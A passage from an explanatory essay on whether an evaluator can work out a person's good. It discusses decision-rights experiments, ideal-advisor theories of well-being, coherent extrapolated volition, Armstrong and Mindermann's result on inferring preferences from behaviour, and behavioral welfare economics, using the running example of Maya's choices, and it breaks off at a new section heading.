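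The remaining 26% isn't an estimate of q, since some mismatches may have been the participants' own slips, and a wrong guess between two nearly equal lotteries does little harm. When the agent had their earlier choices, it matched 99% of their decisions on the easy pairs. The participants' judgement of the agents is more worrying. They had to say whether an agent using their choices or one using their instructions should decide for them. Among those for whom one did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than chance. People may be no better at judging whether q is below 0.39.

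### What people pay to keep a decision

Maya may also want to make the choice herself. If that is worth c to her, choosing alone is worth 7 + c, and she should prefer choosing alone to even a perfect delegate once c is above 1.8. Measuring c is hard because people who hold on to a decision may do so because they expect to decide better than anyone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate that expectation from the value people place on making the choice themselves.

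In their experiment, a "principal" could keep the right to run a project or hand it to an "agent". Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and decided how much effort to put in. More effort made success more likely, but the person in charge bore the cost. Each principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand over control. At that minimum, she should have found keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

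Keeping control and giving it up each amounted to a lottery with known payments and probabilities. Later, the experimenters offered the principals the same lotteries with no mention of projects or agents, and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to them. If control had no value in itself, the two lotteries should have been worth the same. The 69 principals of Bartling and colleagues valued the lottery from giving up control 16.7% more on average, so they had forgone about that much in the first part to stay in charge. The difference was positive for 83% of them, and the average difference was positive in all ten versions of the game.

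The premium rose with the stakes. It was also higher when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, so it probably wouldn't disappear if the delegate wanted exactly what Maya wants. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found a premium in both France and Japan and tested three possible motives for it: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. If that is right, people might be reluctant to hand decisions even to a machine that wouldn't try to dominate them.

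Adding 16.7% to the 7 that Maya gets by deciding alone raises it to about 8.2, so delegating is better only if q is below about 0.14. This is a rough illustration, since the experiment measured money rather than utility, and its principals weren't ill. Someone frightened by a diagnosis might prefer to have someone else decide, which would make c negative.

A preference for choosing doesn't refute Good's theorem, because an evaluator with Maya's complete utility function would count who chooses as part of the outcome. If telling her about her illness cost nothing, it would tell her and leave the choice to her, which is worth 8.8 + c. (Whether she has a right to decide even when c is zero is a question about authority, and no calculation of this kind can answer it.)

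The proof would still hold if we replaced Maya's 10, 6 and 0 with Leo's utilities or with numbers the evaluator had made up. An informed choice would still do at least as well on average, by those numbers, as an uninformed one. The theorem therefore supports handing over evaluation once there is a function to evaluate, but it doesn't determine where that function comes from. If Maya has never thought about what living with the safe treatment would be like, someone has to supply the 6 before the delegate can calculate anything.

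## The fully informed self, and whether it would give one answer

Maya herself could supply the 6 if she knew exactly what living with the safe treatment was like. Many philosophers have gone further and defined a person's good as whatever their better-informed self would want. An evaluator would then have something definite to work out, if such a self is possible and would give one answer. Supporters of the idea disagree about which of a person's faults to correct, and critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the way it requires.

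### What each judge corrects and keeps

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) describes an ideal observer who knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. The observer has no special concern for any particular person or thing, feels no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred, reacts consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's theory, an act is right if any such observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly by approving of it. This corrects ignorance, weak imagination and favouritism, but keeps nothing particular to Maya. The observer would know that she likes balconies more than most people do, and might approve of her getting one, but wouldn't share her liking.

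Another idealised evaluator is a person's ideal self, which is the person as she would be if she were fully informed and free of reasoning errors. Full-information accounts hold that what is good for her is whatever her ideal self would want, either for itself or for her. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 traces the idea back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered whether a person's future good is what she would want now if she foresaw the consequences of everything she could do.

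Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a test for the desires a person already has. She repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available information that could affect a desire, without anyone persuading, rewarding or punishing her. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and a desire that survives it is rational. Suppose Maya has avoided dogs since one bit her when she was four. If thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite would remove her aversion, the aversion is irrational. The procedure corrects false beliefs and the effects of untypical experiences, but it keeps any desire that the facts can't change, even if only because the desire is deeply ingrained. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas Sidgwick requires full information.

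The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he defined a person's true preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in the best state of mind for choosing. This definition corrects for haste and distress as well as ignorance. Harsanyi accepted people's tastes, however odd, but thought that society should ignore preferences that come from malice or envy, even when they are true preferences. A spiteful man, for example, might still prefer his neighbour's ruin after all these corrections.

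*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989) defines values as the things we would tend to value in ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker doesn't value cigarettes if she craves them but wishes she didn't. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. The definition therefore corrects for poor imagination but still relies on our wishes about our own desires. It also raises the question of who "we" are. If people who had all imagined a solitary life equally fully would still disagree about it, there may be one answer for Maya and people like her and another for everyone else. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes such disagreement as a recurring problem for theories of this kind.

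### Why the ideal self has to give advice

Suppose Maya wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for her, but her ideal self doesn't want to look it up because it already knows. So an account that identifies her good with what her ideal self wants for itself gets this case wrong. The example comes from crazy88 and a co-author, who use it to explain why several philosophers came to treat the ideal self as an adviser.

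Peter Railton made this change in *Facts and Values* (1986). On his account, Maya's good is what she would want her actual self to want or pursue if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. This ideal self is called an ideal advisor. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls the actual person A and the advisor A+. A+ reasons and remembers better than A, and knows A's history, body and mind, the laws of nature, and every option open to A. A+ doesn't need to look up the film, but wants A to look it up.

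The change also helps where learning has altered the ideal self's tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose ideal self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The ideal self's wish to spend the day on a hard proof has little bearing on what is good for the labourer. If the ideal self acts as an advisor instead, it can take into account that he wouldn't enjoy the proof.

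But Shemmer points out that the advisor needs some standard for making such adjustments. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this reflects John's own aims and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. If Maya's ideal self wanted leisure for itself and toil for her, we would suspect it of perversely wanting her to suffer. We can't rule this out by requiring the advisor to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the account was supposed to define.

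Shemmer tries requiring that the advice be reasonable for the actual person to accept, at least if somebody she had reason to trust could see why. Suppose Maya's ideal self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't demand. It can't reasonably want her to convert too, since it has nothing to tell her that would justify converting. This requirement avoids the circle, but it would also exclude a love of opera from Maya's good if her ideal self came to love opera only by hearing a great deal of it and couldn't justify the change to anyone else. Shemmer accepts that such a restriction conflicts with what most people think of as a person's good.

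### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He was looking for a goal to give a powerful AI, and proposed "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. Besides correcting ignorance and bad reasoning, the proposal allows people's characters to change in directions they themselves would want.

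In a comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky explained how this might work for one person. Suppose Maya reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. An AI that had learned to predict her decisions would predict that she will drink it. If the AI could separate what she wants from what she believes, it could replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the decision again, and the corrected Maya would leave the glass alone. Yudkowsky expected the separation to be difficult, because an accurate model of how a human decides would be very messy and wouldn't contain a tidy utility function.

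The post argues that extrapolation has a different purpose from Railton's account. Railton defines a person's good, so any case where the advisor gets it wrong counts against him. Extrapolation is a way of finding out what that good is, and it can be useful even if it is only roughly right, just as an opinion poll can be a good guide to an election without deciding who wins. Several of the objections below would therefore refute a definition but only raise difficulties for a method.

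Yudkowsky didn't assume the method would always give one answer. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself.

### Living every life

Suppose Maya could still become a nun, a trawler skipper or the mother of a large family. To advise her, A+ has to know what each life would be like for her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that this requirement makes the whole approach unworkable. He holds that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, because no description would tell them what they need to know. A+ would therefore have to live these lives, or go through something equivalent.

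If A+ lives a person's possible lives one after another and remembers each, memories of the early lives distort the experience of the later ones. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of living there are. Nobody who remembered spending forty years as a trawler skipper could experience that life. In Campbell's simpler example, several of a person's possible lives include 1963. News of President Kennedy's assassination would shock the actual person in any of those lives, but it can shock A+ only once.

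Sobel considers having A+ forget each life before beginning the next, and recover all the memories at the end. A+ then experiences each life authentically, but can't compare them until the end, when it is no longer the person who lived any of them. If A+ loved the silence of the convent as a nun, but would have found it unbearable as a skipper, it ends up judging the nun's contentment with a skipper's memories that the nun never had. It might undervalue the convent for that reason, and there is no further judge who could check.

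Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that fully appreciating one life can require being a person who can't fully appreciate another. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains that someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, by contrast, wouldn't change her tastes. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to take on a different personality for each, and might have none of its own on which to base a preference.

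Rosati shows that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to serious difficulties, but Norlin doesn't think this proves that one is impossible. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to a related argument of Rosati's by treating a person's ideals about what sort of person to be as part of their motivation. If Maya already hopes to become more patient with people, her advisor can keep that hope as a starting point when it considers both lives. This helps only if her ideals bear on the choice, and perhaps none of them favours the convent over the trawler.

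One could also deny that a judge must live a life to evaluate it. Zimmerman (2020) describes how people make informed decisions about unfamiliar things by combining past experience, present preferences and an understanding of how the world is organised. Maya has been alone for a week, sung in a choir and got up before dawn, so she knows something about life in a convent. But such inferences are likely to be least reliable for the choices that change people most, which are the ones Sobel and Rosati have in mind.

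### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell defends a version of the forgetting procedure by giving the judge a more limited task. A+ only has to say which life *felt* better from moment to moment, not which one it wants for A. It enters each life as if in a dream that seems real while it lasts, remembers it perfectly on waking, and can repeat it as often as it likes.

A+ then compares the lives in pairs. A life scores two points for each win, one for each comparison too close to call, and none for each loss. Suppose X and Y are too close to call, as are Y and Z, but X clearly feels better than Z. X scores 1 + 2 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2, and Z scores 1 + 0 = 1. The scores rank X first, Y second and Z third, even though A+ couldn't directly distinguish X from Y or Y from Z.

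The method is sound if each life has some overall level of satisfaction and A+ notices any difference above a fixed size. A more satisfying life then beats every life that a less satisfying one beats, and loses only to lives that also beat the less satisfying one, so its score can't be lower. If there are no such levels, A+ may give different answers depending on its own outlook, and Campbell admits that he knows of no adequate solution.

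Even where the method works, it ranks lives only by how they feel. Campbell restricts it to this because a person's most satisfying possible life might be that of a serial killer, and her informed self could know this and still not want that life for her. Maya may also prefer a life that feels worse, as most people would if they had to choose between the two pills. The method therefore answers Sobel about how lives feel, where a common measure for all lives is most plausible, but not about anything else a person might value.

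### How much information, and in what form

Norlin suggests that a weaker requirement would escape Rosati's argument. Maya's ideal self would have to know everything Maya is capable of knowing, rather than everything about her options. Maya can find out about the bar under the sunny flat without becoming a chameleon. Brandt's version is already fairly modest, because it requires only the information available at the time.

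Loeb (1995) objects that limiting the information to the science of the person's day makes what is good for her depend implausibly on the date. Suppose Maya's great-grandfather loved cigarettes in 1920, before scientists had established how dangerous they were. His desire to smoke could easily have survived Brandt's procedure, which would mean that smoking was good for him. Most of us would say that it was bad for him and that he had no way of knowing.

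Loeb thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of limit. Full-information theories appeal to two strong intuitions, and he argues that no single theory can satisfy both. Roughly, a person's good should be something that can move her, and it should also be something she can be wrong about and learn more about. Giving the ideal self more information lets the actual person be more mistaken about her good, but it also takes the ideal self's concerns further from the ones that move her. An account that stays close to her present motives leaves too little room for mistakes, as in the case of the great-grandfather's cigarettes.

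Agreeing on the facts may not settle what a fully informed person would want. Velleman (1988), criticising Brandt, argues that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations can move people differently. An evaluator could tell Maya about the bar by giving her its closing time and a noise reading in decibels, playing a recording of the music at the volume she would hear in bed, or showing her a film of the regulars laughing together on a Thursday night. All three are accurate, but she might turn down the flat after hearing the recording and take it after seeing the film.

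Brandt asks for information in an ideally vivid form, but the recording and the film are both vivid. Showing her everything doesn't settle the matter either, because his procedure works by repetition and its result could depend on how many times she hears the recording and sees the film. Vividness can also affect desires in ways that are irrelevant to the decision. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard suggested that a vivid enough awareness of people's insides might make him unable to bear eating with them, but few would conclude that he had been wrong to enjoy it before.

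A defender could sensibly require the representation to be fair or relevant, but someone then has to decide what counts as fair or relevant, and they can't do that from the facts alone. In the case of the bar, every reasonable representation probably leads to the same answer once Maya has tried sleeping through the recording. The objection is stronger when she is choosing a whole way of life, because a film of any life has to leave out nearly all of it.

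### Too many voices

Sobel's best-known objection relies only on ordinary changes in a person's outlook over time. Maya's outlook changes as she ages, so there is one ideal self for Maya at 25, another for Maya at 45, and so on. These ideal selves may know exactly the same facts and still give different advice. crazy88 and the co-author report three responses and find a problem with each. Choosing one age as the authority looks arbitrary. The claim that all the ideal selves would agree is substantial and needs its own defence. Combining their views requires some way of trading one off against another.

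We can't simply add up their utilities, because the zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary. If we multiplied every number in the 65-year-old Maya's function by ten, the function would describe her preferences just as well, but she would win nearly every disagreement.

The post proposes a parliament, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Maya, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of them would sit in the parliament, vote on her options and make deals with one another. The post's authors say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

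Voting alone can fail in a familiar way. Suppose three members have to decide where Maya should live:

| Starting age | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | City | Coast | Abroad |
| 45 | Coast | Abroad | City |
| 65 | Abroad | City | Coast |

Two of the three prefer the city to the coast, two prefer the coast to living abroad, and two prefer living abroad to the city. Each member's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, as Maya's did with the three flats.

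Deals between members can break the circle. If the member extrapolated from age 65 cares less about where Maya lives than about how much she saves, she could support the city in return for the youngest member's vote on savings. The result then depends on what else is on the agenda and who has the most to bargain with. Under different rules, the members could choose the coast, and Maya might ask, as cousin_it would, why one set of rules is the right one.

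The result also depends on which versions of Maya are in the parliament. According to the post, if most of her possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament picked at random would produce "a vote by the mad". We could exclude the insane versions, but then we would be judging for ourselves which changes count as damage. People would disagree about whether to exclude versions with milder changes, such as becoming very religious or very ambitious.

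A more cautious rule, like the one economists use for incomplete preferences, would count one option as better for Maya only if every ideal self ranked it higher. Because the three members above disagree about the city, the coast and living abroad, this rule would leave those options unranked, and Maya would have to choose among them herself. The three might still all agree that any of these is better than a room above a noisy bar. An account of a person's good can reasonably leave some lives unranked, just as a definition of baldness can leave some cases undecided.

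### Madness and preferring death

Sobel also worries that remembering hundreds of lives at once would drive the ideal self insane. A defender can stipulate that it stays sane, just as it is already stipulated to make no errors. A critic could reply that anyone enough like Maya to speak for her might be unable to stay sane, in which case a sane advisor would be too unlike her. This objection is weaker than the others because it depends on how a human memory would cope, and full-information accounts don't limit the advisor to a human memory. But each added ability makes the advisor less like Maya.

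The parliament avoids both this problem and the distortion that comes with recovered memories, because each member lives only one life and nobody has to forget anything. But no member has the experience to compare its own life with the others. The former nun and the former skipper can bargain, but each might be badly wrong about how good the other's life was. The post accepts that this could defeat a definition of a person's good, but leaves open whether it would also ruin the method.

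Sobel's last objection is that the ideal self, having enjoyed something close to perfection, might decide that its limited counterpart would be better off dead. That judgment could sometimes be right, for instance about someone facing nothing but agony, but Sobel worries that the contrast between the two lives would bias the ideal self. A person who had suffered severe brain damage might judge her life worthless because she kept comparing it with what she had lost, even if it still contained a good deal of enjoyment. Maya's ideal self might judge her ordinary life in the same way.

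The post finds no clear answer to this in the parliament. Perhaps an ideal self that had lived many ordinary lives would have grown fond of some of them, though it is hard to say how likely that is. Idealising less is a more reliable remedy. A Maya who knows about the bar and has slept on the decision lacks the perfection that could make her look down on ordinary lives. We could no longer consult a version of her that knows everything, but we don't need one for most choices.

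### An evaluator who was never Maya

An evaluator needn't be anyone's ideal self. The delegate that chose Maya's treatment was only a well-informed agent with her utility function, and the theorem in its favour took that function as given. If an outside evaluator has to work out the function, some of Sobel's objections no longer apply. It doesn't have to live Maya's possible lives, because it can predict how she would respond to them, as a dietician can predict how a patient will feel after a month without sugar without having given it up. The evaluator can also compare predictions about the nun and the skipper without either one altering its judgement, and it has no memories of those lives that could threaten its sanity.

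The evaluator needn't have contempt for ordinary lives either, unless it asks what a perfected Maya would say and adopts her verdict. It would then take on her bias along with her knowledge. Velleman's problem also returns if the evaluator predicts what Maya would want after learning about the bar, because it has to decide whether she learns about it from the recording or the film.

The problem of too many voices affects the outside evaluator as much as the ideal self. The evaluator may correctly predict that Maya would rate the convent 9 and the trawler 2 if she became a nun, and the reverse if she became a skipper, but it would still need a way to choose between the two sets of ratings. A detailed enough simulation of the different Mayas might also create beings with interests of their own. crazy88's post raises this concern about the parliament.

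An outsider also has more trouble than an ideal self in finding a standard for its advice. We expect Maya's ideal self to share at least some of her concerns, because it began as Maya. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based accounts as a demand that the ends by which we judge a person's life mustn't be completely alien to her own. An outside evaluator meets this demand only if somebody has given it her ends. At least it doesn't face Shemmer's circle, provided that it is only looking for Maya's good and not defining it. Its designers can tell it to be benevolent, as a hospital tells its nurses, without first having a definition of well-being. (Whether Maya must accept the verdict of either kind of judge is a question about authority, which Rosati and the philosopher David Enoch have both pressed.)

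Railton's theory suggests another way for an outsider to proceed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and clear liquids would do him more good. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink them because of how the actual Lonnie's body works. An evaluator that knows those facts can recommend clear liquids without imagining an ideal Lonnie. It could deal with Maya's need for sleep in the same way. Such facts don't seem to settle the choice between the convent and the trawler, since either life would help to make Maya someone who valued it.

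## Telling a person's mistakes from their preferences

Lonnie's craving for milk is an easy case, because a doctor can check what a dehydrated body needs. Maya's case is harder if she hears about the bar, shrugs, and takes the sunny flat anyway. She may be underestimating how badly she will sleep, or she may think a balcony is worth some lost sleep. An evaluator should correct only for the underestimate, but Maya signs the same lease either way. There is a proof that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to tell a mistake from a preference.

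### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The proof comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and does the job of a utility function. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. The behaviour, π, is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so

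p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn π, and has to infer both p and R from it. This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and being asked for the first one.

Say Maya drinks coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner, and could have had either drink both times. At least three pairs of planner and reward function produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Coffee at breakfast | Tea at breakfast | Coffee after dinner | Tea after dinner |
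|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: always coffee, then tea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator that accepted the rational explanation would serve Maya her usual drinks. If it accepted the anti-rational explanation, it would swap them, and if it accepted the indifferent one, any drink would do. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so we could replace the zero rewards with any other numbers and Maya would still drink the same things. This is enough to prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

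More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can already predict everything Maya would do. Asking her doesn't help either, since her answer is just more behaviour. A planner that made her choose whatever she hated could also make her say she loved it. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that an evaluator without further assumptions can't limit its loss by being careful. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

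It is implausible that Maya is anti-rational, but she could be making a more ordinary mistake. Perhaps she likes coffee better at both times of day and wrongly believes that it keeps her awake. Her false belief would then be part of the planner and her evening tea would be a mistake, but her behaviour would be exactly the same as under the rational explanation.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

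When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Maya's behaviour has a million lines. Any pair that fits her also produces her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a million lines.

The three pairs in the table are hardly any longer. The indifferent pair takes one extra line, which sets every reward to zero. The rational pair takes a few extra lines, which give a reward of 1 to whatever the million lines would do and 0 to everything else, and then pick the action with the highest reward. Adding two minus signs to the rational pair produces the anti-rational pair.

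A pair that we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include details of Maya's biases. These might include how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine, and why it changes what she will pay for chocolate by more. So if we prefer the simplest pair, we will probably conclude that Maya never makes a mistake or that she wants nothing at all. Even if we found the reasonable pair, adding two minus signs to it would give us another of almost the same length in which she wants the opposite.

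The claim that the reasonable pair is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even the same person judges it differently on different occasions. This suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine where the mistakes are. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the reasonable pair was very short, but they would have to know the reasonable pair first. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as a Maya who is perfectly rational in some situations and indifferent in the rest.

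### Assumptions that would help

An evaluator therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One common assumption, used in the simulations by Milli and her colleagues, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners. But it treats mistakes as random slips, so if Maya drinks tea every evening because of a false belief, the evaluator will conclude that she prefers tea.

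A more useful assumption for Maya's case is that people choose better when they are better informed. The evaluator could show her a month of sleep records in which coffee made no difference. If she switched to coffee, it would count her evening tea as a mistake, and if she kept drinking tea, it would count it as a preference. This seems a sensible test, although nothing in her behaviour proves that her later choice is the one to trust. (As the treatment example showed, an evaluator that gets this wrong can do worse for her than she would do for herself.)

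A commenter called Veedrac thought that the theorem proved less than it seemed to. Armstrong replied in a forum post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, and the two continued the argument in the comments. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can represent temperatures with numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter, and neither scale is simpler, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. In the same way, there may be many mathematical models of Veedrac's preferences, but it is a fact that Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony.

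Armstrong answered that a person's preferences are an interpretation we put on them, not a fact about them, and that we do this using an ability to empathise that evolution gave us. Humans share this ability, so they mostly agree about one another's preferences and come to think of them as part of the world. An AI without the ability could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view it wouldn't be wrong. He thought preferences in this subjective sense were enough, provided somebody could give the AI the same way of interpreting people.

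Veedrac seems right about agony. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and Maya's pain is also a state of her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves accept that looking inside an agent can help. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls. She may be trying to win money, having judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may be trying to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, having judged from his confident manner that he has the only hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show which she was trying to do, as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning.

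Brain signals need interpreting too, and researchers usually do this by comparing them with choices. This may be manageable for pain, which has much the same causes and effects in everyone. It's much less clear that we could tell from a brain scan whether Maya's shrug about the bar was a mistake. So Veedrac's reply makes it reasonable to dismiss the anti-rational Maya, but it doesn't help much with cases where an evaluator would be in doubt.

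### Counting only consistent choices

Economists have a similar problem. They traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices, which amounts to assuming a rational planner. That assumption is hard to keep when choices depend on how a question is asked, as in preference reversals and anchoring.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed using only the choices that don't conflict. On their definition, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. They write this as x P* y. Suppose Maya eats at a canteen that sometimes puts healthy food first and sometimes sweet food:

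| On offer | Her choice when healthy food comes first | Her choice when sweet food comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, stale crackers | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, stale crackers | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, cake, stale crackers | Fruit | Cake |

She never takes the crackers when she could have fruit or cake, so fruit P* crackers and cake P* crackers. But she has taken fruit when cake was available and cake when fruit was available, so P* doesn't rank fruit against cake. The manager can use P* to rule out putting the crackers first, but not to decide between fruit and cake.

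The relation handles cycles better. Maya chose the sunny flat over the plain one, the plain one over the cheap one, and the cheap one over the sunny one. If all three choices were unambiguous, she couldn't choose any flat when offered all three, because another would rule it out. But she will choose one. Suppose she chooses the sunny flat. She has then taken it when the cheap one was available, so the cheap flat is no longer unambiguously chosen over it. The relation now ranks the sunny flat above the plain one and the plain one above the cheap one, and leaves the sunny and cheap flats unranked. Her own choice from the full set breaks the cycle, and it is a better basis for doing so than an evaluator's guess about which answer to reverse.

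Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Bernheim defends the approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, arguing that it needs no untestable assumptions about the aims behind people's choices. But a criterion that never overrules a choice can't detect a mistake that a person makes every time. If Maya always took sunny flats without asking about noise, it would rank them above quiet ones.

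They allow for refinements, such as leaving out choices that a person made under a misunderstanding. Leaving out choices can only add rankings, because "never" is more easily true of a shorter list. If we leave out Maya's choices when sweet food came first, we get fruit P* cake. If we leave out her other choices instead, we get cake P* fruit. So the method can rank fruit and cake only after somebody has decided which of her choices were mistakes.

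### The inner rational agent

Other economists do try to tell mistakes from preferences. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, and argue that it relies on an odd picture of human beings, in which everyone contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences. The agent is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants, and purifying the person's preferences would mean removing that shell.

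They test the picture with an imaginary character called SuperReasoner, who has an ordinary person's psychology but reasons perfectly. The canteen example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that a canteen should display its food in the way that leaves customers best off by their own standards. Suppose SuperReasoner walks in and finds the cake at the front. He knows all about sugar and understands how displays affect people. But he also has an ordinary customer's feelings, and the cake looks more appealing at the front, so he may well take it. If the fruit is at the front the next day, he may take that instead.

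It is hard to say what mistake he has made. He can work out by reasoning what follows from his aims and whether his beliefs contradict one another, but not how much to want cake. He could consistently describe his preferences by saying that he wants cake when the cake looks tempting and fruit when the fruit does. An economist who calls this an error must also assume that a display shouldn't affect what anybody wants, and that assumption doesn't follow from perfect reasoning.

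This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point. We can treat the effect of the display as a bias by putting it in the planner, or as a taste by putting it in the reward function. SuperReasoner also shows that assuming a better planner doesn't settle whether the effect is a bias or a taste.

The usual reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). He argues that we can understand purified preferences as structurally rational ones. A teacher can correct the contradictions in a pupil's essay without assuming the pupil has a flawless version in her head, and an economist can look for a consistent version of Maya's preferences in the same way.

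This removes the odd picture, but a contradiction can usually be resolved in more than one way. Always preferring fruit to cake would be consistent, and so would always preferring cake. Preferring whichever is at the front would be consistent too, if we describe the options as "cake at the front" and "cake at the back". An economist can use Beck's standard to recognise a purified set of preferences, but not to choose among the sets that meet it.

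Another reply is to require only that preferences be informed, not ideal. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates theories that use a person's actual preferences, her informed ones and her ideal ones, and defends the informed version against several objections, including the one about inner agents. This works well for the flat, because Maya lacked a fact about the bar. It is less useful in the canteen, where she can already see the cake and the fruit. Also, not everyone who appeals to purified preferences holds the view that Infante and his colleagues attack. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had criticised their paper, doesn't fully endorse that view.

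Perhaps the best reply is to accept that some preferences depend on circumstances and ask which circumstances matter to the person. Maya can want ice cream in July and soup in January without being confused. But if she says she doesn't want the order of the counters to influence her lunch, then any influence it has is an error by her own standard. This suggests showing people their inconsistent choices and letting them say which ones, if any, were mistakes.

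### Savage's mistake

The statistician Leonard Savage did this to himself in the 1950s, when the economist Maurice Allais caught him breaking one of his own axioms. Allais's problem is easiest to follow as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C | Gamble D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
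| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage preferred A to B because A would make him rich for certain. He also preferred D to C, because both would probably pay nothing and D had the much larger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. For tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B to D, so if he prefers A to B, he should prefer C to D. This follows from the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom.

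Savage decided that he preferred C after all, and wrote that in changing his mind he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend this as genuine reasoning, against the philosopher John Broome's doubt about whether people can reason their way to meeting the requirements of rationality. But the table only showed Savage that his two preferences conflicted. He still had to decide which to give up, and the table would have supported switching from A to B just as well. Allais thought Savage needn't have given up either preference, because certainty is worth something in itself.

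Other people have been harder to persuade. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people problems of this kind, along with arguments against their choices. Those who had broken the principle mostly kept breaking it. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, so Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments in *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?* (2024). Each participant read the case for the opposite choice and then chose again. The violations largely persisted, and Humphrey and Kruse reported similar results in 2025.

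### When people revise their choices

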